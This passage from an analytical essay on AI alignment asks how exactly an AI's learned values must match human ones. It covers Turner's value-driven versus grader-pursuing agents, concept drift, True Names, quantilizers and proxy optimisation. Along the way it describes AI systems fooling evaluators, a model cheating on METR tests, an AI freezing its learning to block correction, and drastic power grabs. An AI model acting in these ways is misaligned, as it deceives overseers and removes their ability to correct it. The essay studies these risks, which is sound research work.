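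Steiner replied that markets produce good nails only within limits, for instance while factory owners aren't too clever at getting round them. Wentworth accepted the limits and said the advantage of having the theory is knowing where they are. Byrnes raised a harder objection in the same discussion. He expects scientists may eventually be able to write down the process by which his brain acquired its preferences. Those preferences would still contradict one another and give no sensible guidance in some situations, and what an AI should do about that is a normative question.

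Wentworth's warning is a good one, because failing to find an answer is weak evidence that none exists. But in all his examples, people could check a proposed answer. A biologist can test a theory against the cell, and a carpenter can hammer in the nail. It isn't clear how anyone could test a rule for trading t against s at a level of s that no one has experienced.

### What a perfect copy would do

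Suppose that two versions of the human concept, U₁ and U₂, both fit everything that people have ever said, but differ by Δ on some outcome. For any learned score V,

|V − U₁| + |V − U₂| ≥ |U₁ − U₂| = Δ

so V must be wrong by at least Δ/2 according to one of them. If this outcome is within reach, the 2δ bound proved earlier can't promise a loss smaller than Δ by both versions, however good the training. In the model with t and s, the theories differ by 200 when s is 100. A "near-exact match" has no meaning there until someone chooses a version to match.

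A copy could also count as perfect if it reproduced people's uncertainty. But an optimiser still has to choose something. If it gives A and B equal weight, s cancels out, and chance or some other goal determines the value of s. If it gives A 51% of the weight, the combined score is t + 0.02s and the best choice is s = 100, whereas with 49% the best choice is s = −100. No survey of human opinion could measure the weights precisely enough for anyone to be comfortable with such a large change in the outcome.

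One solution is to keep the optimiser away from outcomes on which the theories disagree. If it must keep s between -1 and 1, then t alone is within 1 point of both theories' scores. Maximising t then loses at most 2 points on either theory, compared with the best outcome still allowed. The result scores at least 9 on both, far better than anything in ordinary life, but supporters of each theory give up an outcome they would have valued at 110. A commenter on Alexander's essay similarly advised sticking to actions that several moral systems endorse. Another replied that this is excellent advice for anyone without the power to remake the world, which includes everyone now alive, but becomes a problem for a being with that power.

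To stay inside the region of agreement, the optimiser also needs a way to detect where that region ends. Models fitted to the same human judgements tend to give similar outputs near the data and different ones far from it, so differences between them are a useful warning, though they won't reveal mistakes that all the models share. Byrnes's worry also applies here, because an AI that can gradually change what people approve of can also move the region of agreement.

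The alternative is to specify how the concept should extend to cases that people haven't settled. Byrnes points out that asking people in advance gets contradictory answers, or none. Requiring them to be happy with the result afterwards rewards brainwashing, since a brainwashed person would be happy. Someone in the same discussion suggested combining the two by considering only small changes to what the person would have done anyway, and choosing the one that maximises the lower of their approval now and their approval afterwards. The proposer conceded that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn the person into somebody else.

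A more ambitious answer is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One commenter on Byrnes's post regards it as a necessary part of a good future, while another thinks people are bundles of contradictory desires with no coherent extrapolation. Byrnes asks whether a person given unlimited time to think would go mad, and how many people's reflections would lead them to true beliefs.

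If designers don't choose an extension, training will still produce one. Alexander guesses that random differences in how children start out determine whether they grow up thinking that Finns or Costa Ricans are happier. Similarly, random differences between two training runs could lead one system to push s to 100 and the other to push it to −100, even though both would have passed every test on ordinary cases.

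## Whether an agent would search for the errors in its own concepts

Most of the theorems and experiments so far involve an optimiser that takes a learned score and searches for whatever scores highest. In a series of 2022 essays, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a sensibly built agent would not treat its own values this way. He thinks much of the fear about slightly wrong values comes from assuming it would.

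### Two ways to make a child work hard

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been messing about at school, and gives her two unrealistic ways to change him. She can make him care intensely about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work (Turner calls this child "evaluation-child"), or make him care about working hard ("value-child").

Both would probably start by doing their homework. But evaluation-child wants a favourable judgement from his mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he can think of more ways to get one. Her judgement is flawed, and she might, for example, rate a plan too highly because it involves an attractive gym teacher. If misleading her could earn a better rating than doing homework, evaluation-child has a reason to look for a plan that does so. To keep him working, she would have to judge every plan he could think of correctly.

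Value-child also judges plans, but he isn't aiming for a high rating. If he saw that a plan would only fool him into believing he had worked hard, he would reject it, because he wouldn't actually be working hard.

Turner applies this to an AI whose designers want it to make diamonds. An actor proposes plans, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training makes the actor pursue the grader's output, the AI is aiming at high estimates rather than at diamonds, and it can go wrong without tampering with any machinery. Even if the grade were the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for plans that would have fooled Einstein. The fooling images came from the same kind of search, carried out by evolution instead of a planner.

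Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat cleverer. He makes an exception for AIs that choose from a small set of actions, and for graders that only approve a few plans written out in advance, since these leave little to exploit. He also thinks this actor-grader design wastes effort, because the actor works to trick the grader while the grader works to avoid being tricked.

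### What acting from values might look like

Turner sees a value as an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. He calls these influences shards. A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of shards, such as reaching for a sweet on the table or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. Someone who lost one of them, such as salivating at the word "sweets", would still like sweets. On this view, a person's values need not include any single quantity that the person could maximise.

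He describes value-child's first morning at school. Value-child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. Value-child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in his maths class and learn less. That prediction activates his new desire to work hard, so he looks for the cause of the problem and then for a way to remove it. He asks a friend about problem three in the maths homework and starts walking away. He has considered only a few plans, and never asked which of all possible plans he would rate most highly.

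Agents also choose what to think about next, and Turner expects their values to guide that choice too. Suppose that plan a involves simulating a manipulative superintelligence, which would persuade the agent that a is wonderful. If E is the agent's evaluation, then

E(a) = an enormous number, but E(thinking a through) = −1

The agent can predict that thinking the plan through would end in a trick and few diamonds, so it thinks about better manufacturing methods instead. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, gave a similar account. An agent that knows its evaluator has flaws can use that evaluator to judge the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever scores highest", and will give the plan a low score.

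In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner goes further and says that every plan to aim an AI at a supposedly reliable grading scheme is doomed. Part of his evidence is that reward signals in the brain help to shape what people want, but people don't generally try to maximise those signals, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against trying to make an AI pursue its training objective, which would double the odds that the approach is wrong. That weight seems reasonable. People are real examples of intelligent agents that don't constantly attack their own judgement, but they have very little ability to inspect that judgement or search it for weaknesses.

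### How different the two designs are

Turner also wrote a short program to illustrate a value-driven agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a model to generate five modifications. It adopts one that is predicted to produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah objected that this looks like the design Turner warns against, since the program proposes plans and keeps those that score higher.

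Turner answered that what matters is what the score measures. His program scores a plan by the number of diamonds it predicts the plan will produce. If the score were instead the predicted output of a separate diamond-evaluator, a plan to fool that evaluator would score well. Agents using these two scores would also think of different plans, just as an animal-welfare activist and a businessman do, because training would have given them practice at different things. An agent rewarded for raising an evaluator's output would have learned tricks for doing so.

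Shah accepted that training affects which plans an agent thinks of, but said the argument for safety then has to be about the training. He also thought a grader could do better than Turner expects if it saw all the reasoning behind a plan and gave low marks to plans that would deceive or replace it later. Both designs depend on some part of the system noticing a trick, either a grader or the agent's own model of the world. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the difference between the two designs.

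The distinction still seems real, because only an agent that pursues an evaluator's score gains anything by fooling the evaluator. But a value-driven agent can still misjudge plans, and it can still compare a great many of them.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

A commenter imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience and learning that brain surgery can treat various conditions. He concludes that surgery could make him less easily distracted, asks a friend to operate, and dies. The plan looked good to him because his model of surgery was wrong, not because he was trying to fool himself. Turner agreed that this could happen but replied that value-child at least doesn't seek out such mistakes.

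That difference can be worth a lot. Suppose that one in a million of an agent's ideas is disastrous but looks better than all the others. If the agent considers 500 ideas for each plan, the chance that a given plan ends in disaster is about 0.05%. An agent that looked for such ideas might make them one in ten, and then almost every plan would be a disaster. But even the careful agent should expect about 500 disasters if it makes a million plans. (These figures are the author's own.)

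So an agent that doesn't seek errors can safely search much further than one that does, but there is still a limit. The rate of disastrous ideas may also rise as the agent considers stranger plans, on which nobody has tested its judgement. Another commenter described the same trade-off in human thinking, where a wider search is more likely to find both a brilliant unconventional plan and a terrible one that looks brilliant.

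Turner expects a careful agent to avoid searching where it can predict that its judgement will fail. That should prevent many disasters, but it wouldn't have helped value-child, who had no idea that he was wrong about surgery. Considering only two or three plans wouldn't necessarily help either. Shah pointed out that if those few plans are very good, some earlier process must have selected them, and that process could have its own errors.

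### Errors that the agent would not call errors

Reflection can help an agent only with mistakes that count as mistakes by its own standards. Let E(p) be the agent's rating of plan p, V(p) the value of the plan's actual results by the learned concept, and U(p) their value by the human concept. Then

E − U = (E − V) + (V − U)

The difference E − V is the agent's error in predicting whether it will get what it wants. In the surgery example, E is high and V is very low, so a value-driven agent has strong reason to avoid such plans. The difference V − U is the mismatch between the learned concept and the human one. Even an agent that predicted everything perfectly would have no reason of its own to reduce this mismatch, because it wants V.

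Shah gives the example of an AI that wants diamonds and runs fleets of diamond factories. It finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale even a saving of 0.001% matters, so the AI thinks hard about whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. It is not trying to deceive itself, but each saving moves production towards whatever takes the least energy to make and still fits its concept of a diamond. People may have stopped calling the stones diamonds some time before that point. Another commenter said that the AI would see a clever way to make lots of diamonds where the programmer would see it exploiting a loophole.

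Turner answers that if he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks they disagree about. That is true, and their disagreement does no harm because each can order a different drink. Turner agrees that if an AI wanted paperclips and people wanted love, the AI's plans would be systematically bad for people, but he regards this as a conflict over resources rather than a case of Goodhart's law. The distinction helps to identify the cause of the harm, but people lose the resources either way.

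He also compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He thinks superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, while an AI that pursued evaluations of diamonds would not. This is convincing if colour is a minor preference. But Shah points out that if training rewards the AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", because that thought led it to make diamonds, the AI may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with clear quartz.

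Turner and Shah agree that an AI doesn't need perfect values. Turner expects an AI that strongly values both protecting people and making paperclips to do some of each, which fits the earlier result that moderate errors in weighting can cause little loss. Shah says graders needn't be perfect either, as long as the AI can't exploit their errors. They mostly disagree about which design is easier to achieve. In Turner's summary, Shah thinks either kind of agent would be hard to train, while Turner rates value-driven agents as moderately hard to hard and agents that pursue a grader's output as very hard.

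### Fragility depends on the process

In a review of Katja Grace's essay on whether human values are fragile, Turner argued that the debate had left out a variable. He measures fragility by how much worse the outcome becomes when the motives of the important actors change in a given way, under a given process. By this measure, "Is value fragile?" has no answer until someone specifies both the change and the process.

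For instance, the same flawed model of human values could lead to very different outcomes in a system that picks the plan with the highest score and in a quantilizer, which picks at random from among the better plans. Two people could also agree on how far an AI's values are from human ones and still disagree about the danger, because one imagines a single maximiser taking over quickly and the other imagines many systems that people keep correcting. Turner thought Wentworth's objection about measuring distance was good, but replied that even an agreed measure would not settle the matter.

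This seems right, and the earlier calculations support it. In the example where no case could lie outside a circle, selecting by the same score gave better cases at 13 bits of pressure than at 27.

Turner does not reject Yudkowsky's original claim, which he takes to be about what steers the future. If nothing that shares human values is steering, he sees no reason to expect a good outcome, because most other goals call for different uses of the same resources. But this doesn't imply that every slightly wrong AI would destroy everything of value. He also praised a comment by Steven Byrnes suggesting that an AI that respected people's desire for control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then keep steering the future through the AI, even if some of its other values were wrong.

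### When an agent rebuilds itself

If the outcome depends on the process, it matters whether a value-driven agent would stay value-driven. One commenter argued that being value-driven would be only an intermediate stage. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic and studies from recorded lectures, while his grandmother bakes him cakes. Many of the habits that made him work depended on being at school. If he had only habits to drive him, he might get nothing done until he slowly formed new ones.

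A cleverer child would notice that his old habits all led to hard work. He could then adopt hard work as an explicit goal and plan for it in any situation. This would make him more capable, but it would also turn a collection of influences into something he can maximise.

The explicit goal may also differ from the influences behind it. The commenter imagines a kind person with separate impulses to cheer people up, to be a good friend and not to kill. After much philosophical thought, this person decides that the impulses amount to utilitarianism, and does terrible things for the greater good. Similarly, an AI might decide that its concern for people was really an instance of some more abstract aim that didn't require any people.

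Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become so "smart" that it deludes itself about diamonds. It would have to solve an alignment problem for its own successors, but he thinks its advantages would make that problem easier than the one people face. Shah is less confident. He thinks several people wouldn't be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves if they could edit their own brains.

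Turner's reply addresses errors in E − V, the agent's mistakes about its own aims. But an agent could rebuild itself carefully, preserve V perfectly, and still pursue the mismatch V − U much harder than before. A mismatch that was harmless when it influenced only a few everyday decisions could then become exploitable. Human experience offers limited guidance on this, because the people who reflect on their values, mostly without becoming fanatics, have never been able to rewrite their own minds.

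### Concepts that change during training

In a comment on one of Turner's essays, Charlie Steiner raised the separate concern that a learned concept can drift before the agent can protect it. Training keeps producing situations its designers have never scored. For example, the AI might hide a diamond from the reward system, which would then fail to reward the AI for being near it. Someone might also mix a cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond, in with the real ones.

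Steiner suspects that the world contains many natural concepts close together. If so, small, regular mistakes in the rewards could move the AI from the intended concept to a neighbouring one. He compares this drift to a political opinion changing with the surrounding culture, with little inner conflict at any stage. He contrasts it with heroin, which people usually picture as creating a new desire alongside the old ones.

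Turner replied that the rewards only need to be right in situations that occur during training, and only until the AI is capable enough to steer its own training. That is far less demanding than requiring a grader to be right about every plan the AI could imagine. An AI that no longer wanted to change could set its learning rate to zero, so further rewards would have no effect.

This greatly reduces what designers have to get right, but it makes the early stages of training very important. By the time the AI can protect its concept, the concept may already have drifted, and protecting it then would prevent people from correcting it. Turner accepts another commenter's point that a small change in the strength of one value could sometimes cause an abrupt change in behaviour, and he calls such changes a key source of danger.

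### Where an adversary would come from

Some researchers hold that an AI's safety properties must be adversarially robust, which means they survive an intelligent attempt to break them. Sceptics reply that nothing inside the AI is maliciously looking for its weaknesses. People manage without perfectly robust values. Many inputs make ChatGPT behave badly, but one commenter pointed out that it isn't trying to seek them out, so most users who aren't trying to break it never have the problem.

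Others answered that the adversary could be the AI itself, or the training process that produces it. One sceptic replied that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already built something unsafe. Someone else thought AI companies were doing exactly that.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests gives that worry some support, because the model acted more like evaluation-child than value-child. But METR believes that wording affects how often models cheat, and if it does, that would fit Turner's picture of influences that are active only in some situations. One model's behaviour on a set of software tasks isn't enough to show which picture will fit more capable agents.

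Training is harder to rule out as an adversary. It favours whatever earns reward, including behaviour that a reward model overrates, even if the AI never thinks about the reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) considers alignment plans that use a helper system, such as a reward model, to help train the main AI. It subjectively rates the main AI's ability and incentive to exploit the helper, and finds at least some risk in every plan. It treats an aligned main AI that outsiders can exploit as a lesser concern, because this wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

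People might repair a weak reward model during training by collecting fresh ratings. One commenter suggested that the model might become reliable after enough rounds of ratings, in which case better adversarial robustness would mainly reduce the number of rounds needed. This depends on raters recognising the bad answers, and earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that they always would.

Outsiders can attack an AI whatever its motives. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* lists concerns including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) that could let an attacker run code, attacks that work on several models with similar training data, and the difficulty of managing AIs that interact with other AIs. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety under normal conditions from security against attackers. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still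 be vulnerable to remote hacking. A value-driven AI could be in the same position. Turner accepts that value-child would probably make bad decisions if an enemy of hard work controlled everything he saw.

One of an agent's own desires could even act as a mild adversary to its other values. In Turner's example, a desire for luxury leads an agent to consider buying a gold laptop and to emphasise how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. This emphasis makes the plan appeal to the agent's altruism, much as people talk themselves into things they already want. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is clever enough to find a compromise among its values, but he is making a prediction about minds that nobody has studied.

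The case for near-perfect accuracy is strongest for an AI that pursues an evaluator's score, because that AI has a reason to search for the evaluator's worst mistakes. An advantage of this design is that people may be able to keep improving the separate evaluator after deployment, if the AI lets them. Turner's alternative removes that reason to search for mistakes, and a reflective agent would also try to avoid the ones it could foresee. But training still has to give the agent the right concept. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks could plan carefully, never deceive itself, and still fill the universe with quartz.

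## How exact the match must be for different plans

Many people who worry about slightly wrong concepts conclude that an AI's concept of what is good must match the human one almost exactly. Their argument has four premises:

1. The learned concept differs somewhat from the human concept.
2. The AI optimises the learned concept strongly.
3. Its search reaches cases that the learned concept rates far too highly.
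4. Nothing limits the loss of value in those cases.

If all four premises hold, the outcome is very bad by human standards. Someone who takes the last three for granted can avoid this only by shrinking the difference in premise 1. But people often state only the first two, which aren't enough to support the conclusion. In the earlier example with normal errors, harder selection kept improving the result even though the score differed from real value in almost every case.

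*Alignment By Default* gives some reason to hope that the difference in premise 1 will be minor. Researchers who propose milder forms of optimisation want to make premise 2 false. Turner challenges premise 3 by arguing that a sensible agent wouldn't look for flaws in its own values, and any plan that restricts the search also targets this premise. Grace questioned premise 4 by pointing out that people may be able to fix errors faster than the errors do harm.

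### True Names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth takes the strict side. He retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they switched to total weight. He thinks an AI trained on human ratings would fail in the same way, by producing a world that only looks wonderful.

But Wentworth argues that a concept can have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard someone optimises against it. In his example, an electronic device leaks a radio signal, and its designers make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret signals inside. An adversary may still learn the secrets, because correlation only measures straight-line relationships. For instance, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², their correlation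 is zero, but Y still reveals whether X is 0.

The better target is zero mutual information, where the mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = average of log₂ [ P(X, Y) / (P(X) · P(Y)) ]

In the example with X and X², the mutual information is 0.92 bits. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, in which case no analysis of one can reveal anything about the other.

In the comments, Wentworth added force and temperature as examples of True Names. People trust the modern concept of force partly because experiments keep confirming its relationship to mass and acceleration. For alignment, he would like the True Name of human values, of something that generates them, or of a substitute such as corrigibility. He accepts that people sometimes succeed without one. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But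 people repeatedly got encryption wrong, and without a proof it is hard to tell which parts of a design matter.

Commenters objected to the radio example. One pointed out that no physical device reaches exactly zero mutual information, and that even if a device did, no finite set of measurements could confirm it. For example, two unrelated coins will look related if both happen to land heads, heads, tails. Others replied that engineers know how their devices are built, so they don't have to infer everything from measurements. A thick enough lead wall reduces the leak to whatever level they can tolerate, at least against an ordinary adversary.

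That answer is good engineering, but mutual information is an average, so a tolerance on it has the same weakness as the averages in earlier sections. Suppose a device uses a new 128-bit key each time and broadcasts the whole key once in every 12,800 uses. It leaks only 0.01 bits per use on average, but an adversary who keeps listening will eventually get a complete key (the author's own example). A tolerance that has to withstand a determined search must apply to each use separately.

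Another commenter noted that two variables can have zero mutual information and still reveal each other once a third is known. Suppose the secret is a random bit K, the device's electricity use is an independent random bit E, and the radio signal is 1 when K and E differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about K alone, but together they determine it. Mutual information is still the right definition here, because designers can require that the secret have zero mutual information with all of the adversary's observations taken together. But they have to know what the adversary can observe, so they can have a sound True Name and still apply it to the wrong variables.

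Wentworth responded to the point about tolerances with the reasoning behind the 2δ bound, and said that Goodhart failures come from poor generalisation rather than approximation. So even the strict side doesn't require an exact match, only one without large errors in the options the optimiser can reach.

One commenter thought the essay offered too stark a choice between getting alignment by luck and finding True Names. He suggested that the difficulty depends on how sharply the pressure against human control grows as systems become more capable, which is unknown. Default methods work if the pressure hardly grows, but only True Names will work if it grows without limit. In between, ordinary methods of training and oversight might be enough if people keep improving them.

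### How extreme the optimisation has to be

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sketches the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster. It relies on the extremal effect, in which a slightly wrong measure of value stops correlating with the true one far outside familiar cases. The outcome with the highest score is then no better on average than one picked at random, and to most people a random arrangement of matter is worthless. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

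If the argument worked for every small difference, it would also apply between people, whose moral theories diverge at the extremes, as Alexander described. By the same logic, someone who has changed slightly after reading a book should dread what their new self would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this refutes the argument, but he expects that a great many people would do much better than filling the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Anyone who agrees with him rejects the argument in its most general form.

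In a later essay he asks how strong the optimisation must be for the argument to hold. Paperclips are a misleading example because they are so far from anything people want that even a gentle effort to make them produces little of value. He compares this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary work it might behave much like an AI with the right concepts. He thinks some degree of extremity is needed before the two behave differently, but he regards the amount as an open question.

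The paperclip example also assumes that the AI's values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. An AI could instead get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the resources and need all the galaxies only for the last 1%. It would then lose very little by leaving the rest to people. But if it could easily take everything, and nothing else in its values counted against doing so, the last 1% would still be a reason to take it all.

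Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for the common view that a world with many competing AIs is safer than a world with one, at least when none of the AIs has quite the right values. They might divide the universe between them and fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which would be no better than one AI filling it with paperclips.

The earlier example of friendship and novelty suggests that how exact the match must be depends on whether the AIs make the same mistake. Suppose real value is again x times y, and two AIs have 50 units each. If both omit y, they put all 100 units into x and the value is 0. If one optimises only x and the other only y, they produce 50 of each, for a value of 2,500, which is the best possible. However, friendship and novelty may be worth something only when the same people have both. If each AI fills its own half of the universe with the one it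 optimises, the value is 0 again. Different errors can therefore cancel out, but only if the AIs' outputs are combined in the right way.

### Limiting the optimisation instead

*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the mismatch as inevitable. It lists three reasons why a trained system never quite satisfies its training objective: the network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the data is only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best possible network. None of these errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out. The objective is also only an approximation of what the designers want. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how heavy the tail of the error is or find out in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. The paper therefore calls for a "principled limit" on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Developers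 might stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

The case for premise 1 is convincing, but it proves fairly little, because benign mismatches satisfy premise 1 too. The case for premise 3 is weaker. The paper treats harmful overoptimisation as a plausible default because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the objective ignores. That shows large errors could arise in many ways, but not that the optimiser will favour them. The proposed remedy is also incomplete, because nobody can tell whether a particular limit lies below the point where harm begins if nobody can find that point.

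Jessica Taylor's quantilizer offers a way round this, because it measures the limit from ordinary behaviour instead of from the unknown breaking point. The paper's abstract, which MIRI reprinted, gives the example of an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. To build a quantilizer, the designer first chooses a base distribution D, such as the trades that human traders make. The system ranks these actions by the learned score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to how common it is under D. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every action a has some hidden harm h(a), which is never negative, it follows that

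average harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under D

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% does at most 10 times the average harm of ordinary behaviour, and one that keeps the top 1% does at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, as long as ordinary behaviour does little of it. *When to use quantilization* argues that a person who writes down an objective may forget to mention some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make.

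Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems, including a proof that if all we know about the hidden harm is its average under D, no strategy that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q can guarantee a better result than the quantilizer.

Suppose scores under D are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and real value is the score minus a hidden harm that averages 0.001 under D. The author calculated the table from the bound above.

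| Fraction kept | Average score | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.3% | 3.05 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best when the quantilizer keeps about 0.3% of actions. Real value may keep rising at much smaller fractions, but a designer who knows only the average harm of ordinary actions can't be sure that it will. This is the kind of principled limit that *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for, and setting it requires an estimate of that average harm but not knowledge of where the score stops tracking real value.

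### Where quantilizers fall short

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 0.1% of ordinary actions are disastrous and those actions get the highest scores, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% picks a disaster 10% of the time, and one that keeps the top 0.1% always does.

Difficult tasks make this worse. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer has to keep roughly the top billionth of plans (q ≈ 10⁻⁹) to have a good chance of choosing one that works, and the bound then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. One critic argued that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimiser restricted to strategies that fit into log₂(1/q) bits, about 30 here, and therefore considered the idea a failure. The comparison seems sound, but the limit on bits also produces the guarantee. The method is useful for tasks that ordinary behaviour comes fairly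 close to solving, but it can't make a plan safe if the plan has to be very unlike anything people do.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer makes ten decisions and keeps the top 10% of options each time. If the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, the total is at most 10 times what ordinary behaviour would cause over ten decisions. But some harms depend on the whole sequence, as when a series of ordinary-looking trades corners a market, and a particular sequence can become 10^10 times as likely as it would be under ordinary behaviour. The designer could apply the 10% limit to whole sequences instead, but that is equivalent to keeping about the top 79% at each step, which is hardly any selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long series of decisions and shows that a computer can find the right policy efficiently, but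 it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others.

The bound also assumes that the score never underrates an action. Carey shows that if the score can miss benefits worth up to b, the guaranteed value falls by a further b(1 − q)/q. For a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% (q = 0.01), missed benefits of up to 0.01 reduce the guarantee by 0.99. The reduction is large because small unnoticed benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset a rare disaster in the average. If both the missed benefits and the harms are unlimited, plain imitation of ordinary behaviour is the only strategy with any guarantee.

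Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. In one, the true goal was to keep a hopping robot upright and moving forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. A system trained only on the score leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball game, the system could earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want.

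In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the true goal than systems trained to maximise the score. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of recordings also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Lack of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% was about 38 of the 3,835 recordings for hopping, but only about four of the 380 for pinball.

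These quantilizers learned by copying the best recordings. That method may not work for a system that can plan in ways its teachers can't. A reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that maximising any fixed proxy that leaves out some of what matters will eventually turn out badly, under conditions plausible for many real goals. Neth builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that maximising such a proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, but replaces their compactness condition, which excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. A proxy can surely fail even if there is such a limit.

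Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

In one of Neth's examples, value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that measures only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, so whether the proxy does harm depends on how good things already are. In the strict argument, "the match must be nearly exact" could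 therefore mean that anything less falls short of the best possible future, or that anything less makes the world worse than it is now. The second claim is much stronger and needs a separate argument.

These results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, and Neth accepts that maximising a proxy can improve matters for a while. That suggests a strategy Neth calls "chill optimization", in which people use the best proxy they have, stop as soon as true value starts to fall, and then try to build a better proxy. They only need to tell whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it.

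Even that can be difficult. The harm may be delayed, or true value may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. True value may also start falling immediately, in which case the strategy limits the damage but brings no benefit. And the AI has to let people switch it off, though Neth thinks ensuring this is arguably easier than building a proxy that is right for every situation.

### What each kind of plan requires

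Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's division of alignment into two approaches. One is to build a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and runs the future without accepting any human input. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but still doesn't take over. Requiring a near-exact match makes sense for a Sovereign, because nobody could correct its mistakes, but it is harder to justify as a requirement for every plan.

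To compare plans, suppose the designers accept a 1% chance of a seriously bad outcome. They know how often the learned concept makes serious errors across ordinary cases, but not where those errors fall in the ranking. The figures in the table come from the earlier worst-case bound for k bits of selection.

| Plan | Highest rate of serious errors that guarantees the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Maximisation with 100 bits of search | 1 in 10^32 |
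| Quantilizer keeping the top 1%, used 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 bits of search, no review | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer keeping the top 1%, used once | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 bits of search, then review by people who catch 99% of bad plans | 1 in 1,000 |

The second row assumes that the harm from each use is independent of the others. The error rates in all the rows are low enough to be safe, but a plan could still work with far more errors if they are in harmless places.

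Testing can support some of these plans but not others. Being 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random checks without a serious error, which a well-funded project could manage. No project could run enough checks to establish a rate of 1 in 10^32. For open-ended maximisation, the designers would need a reason to believe that the learned concept has no large errors anywhere. For example, if it is never off by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.01 however long the search runs. Open-ended maximisation seems to need something like a True Name, unless the agent avoids its own errors in the way Turner describes.

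An AI with a bounded task has less to gain from drastic steps. Suppose it values finishing the task at 1 and already has a plan that will succeed with probability 0.999. A drastic step, such as seizing a power station to make sure the electricity stays on, can add at most 0.001. If people would rate the harm from that step at 1, the learned concept could underrate it by a factor of almost 1,000 and still rule the step out. With linear, open-ended values, the same step might bring the AI resources worth a billion, and the learned concept would have to rate the harm at more than a billion to rule it out.

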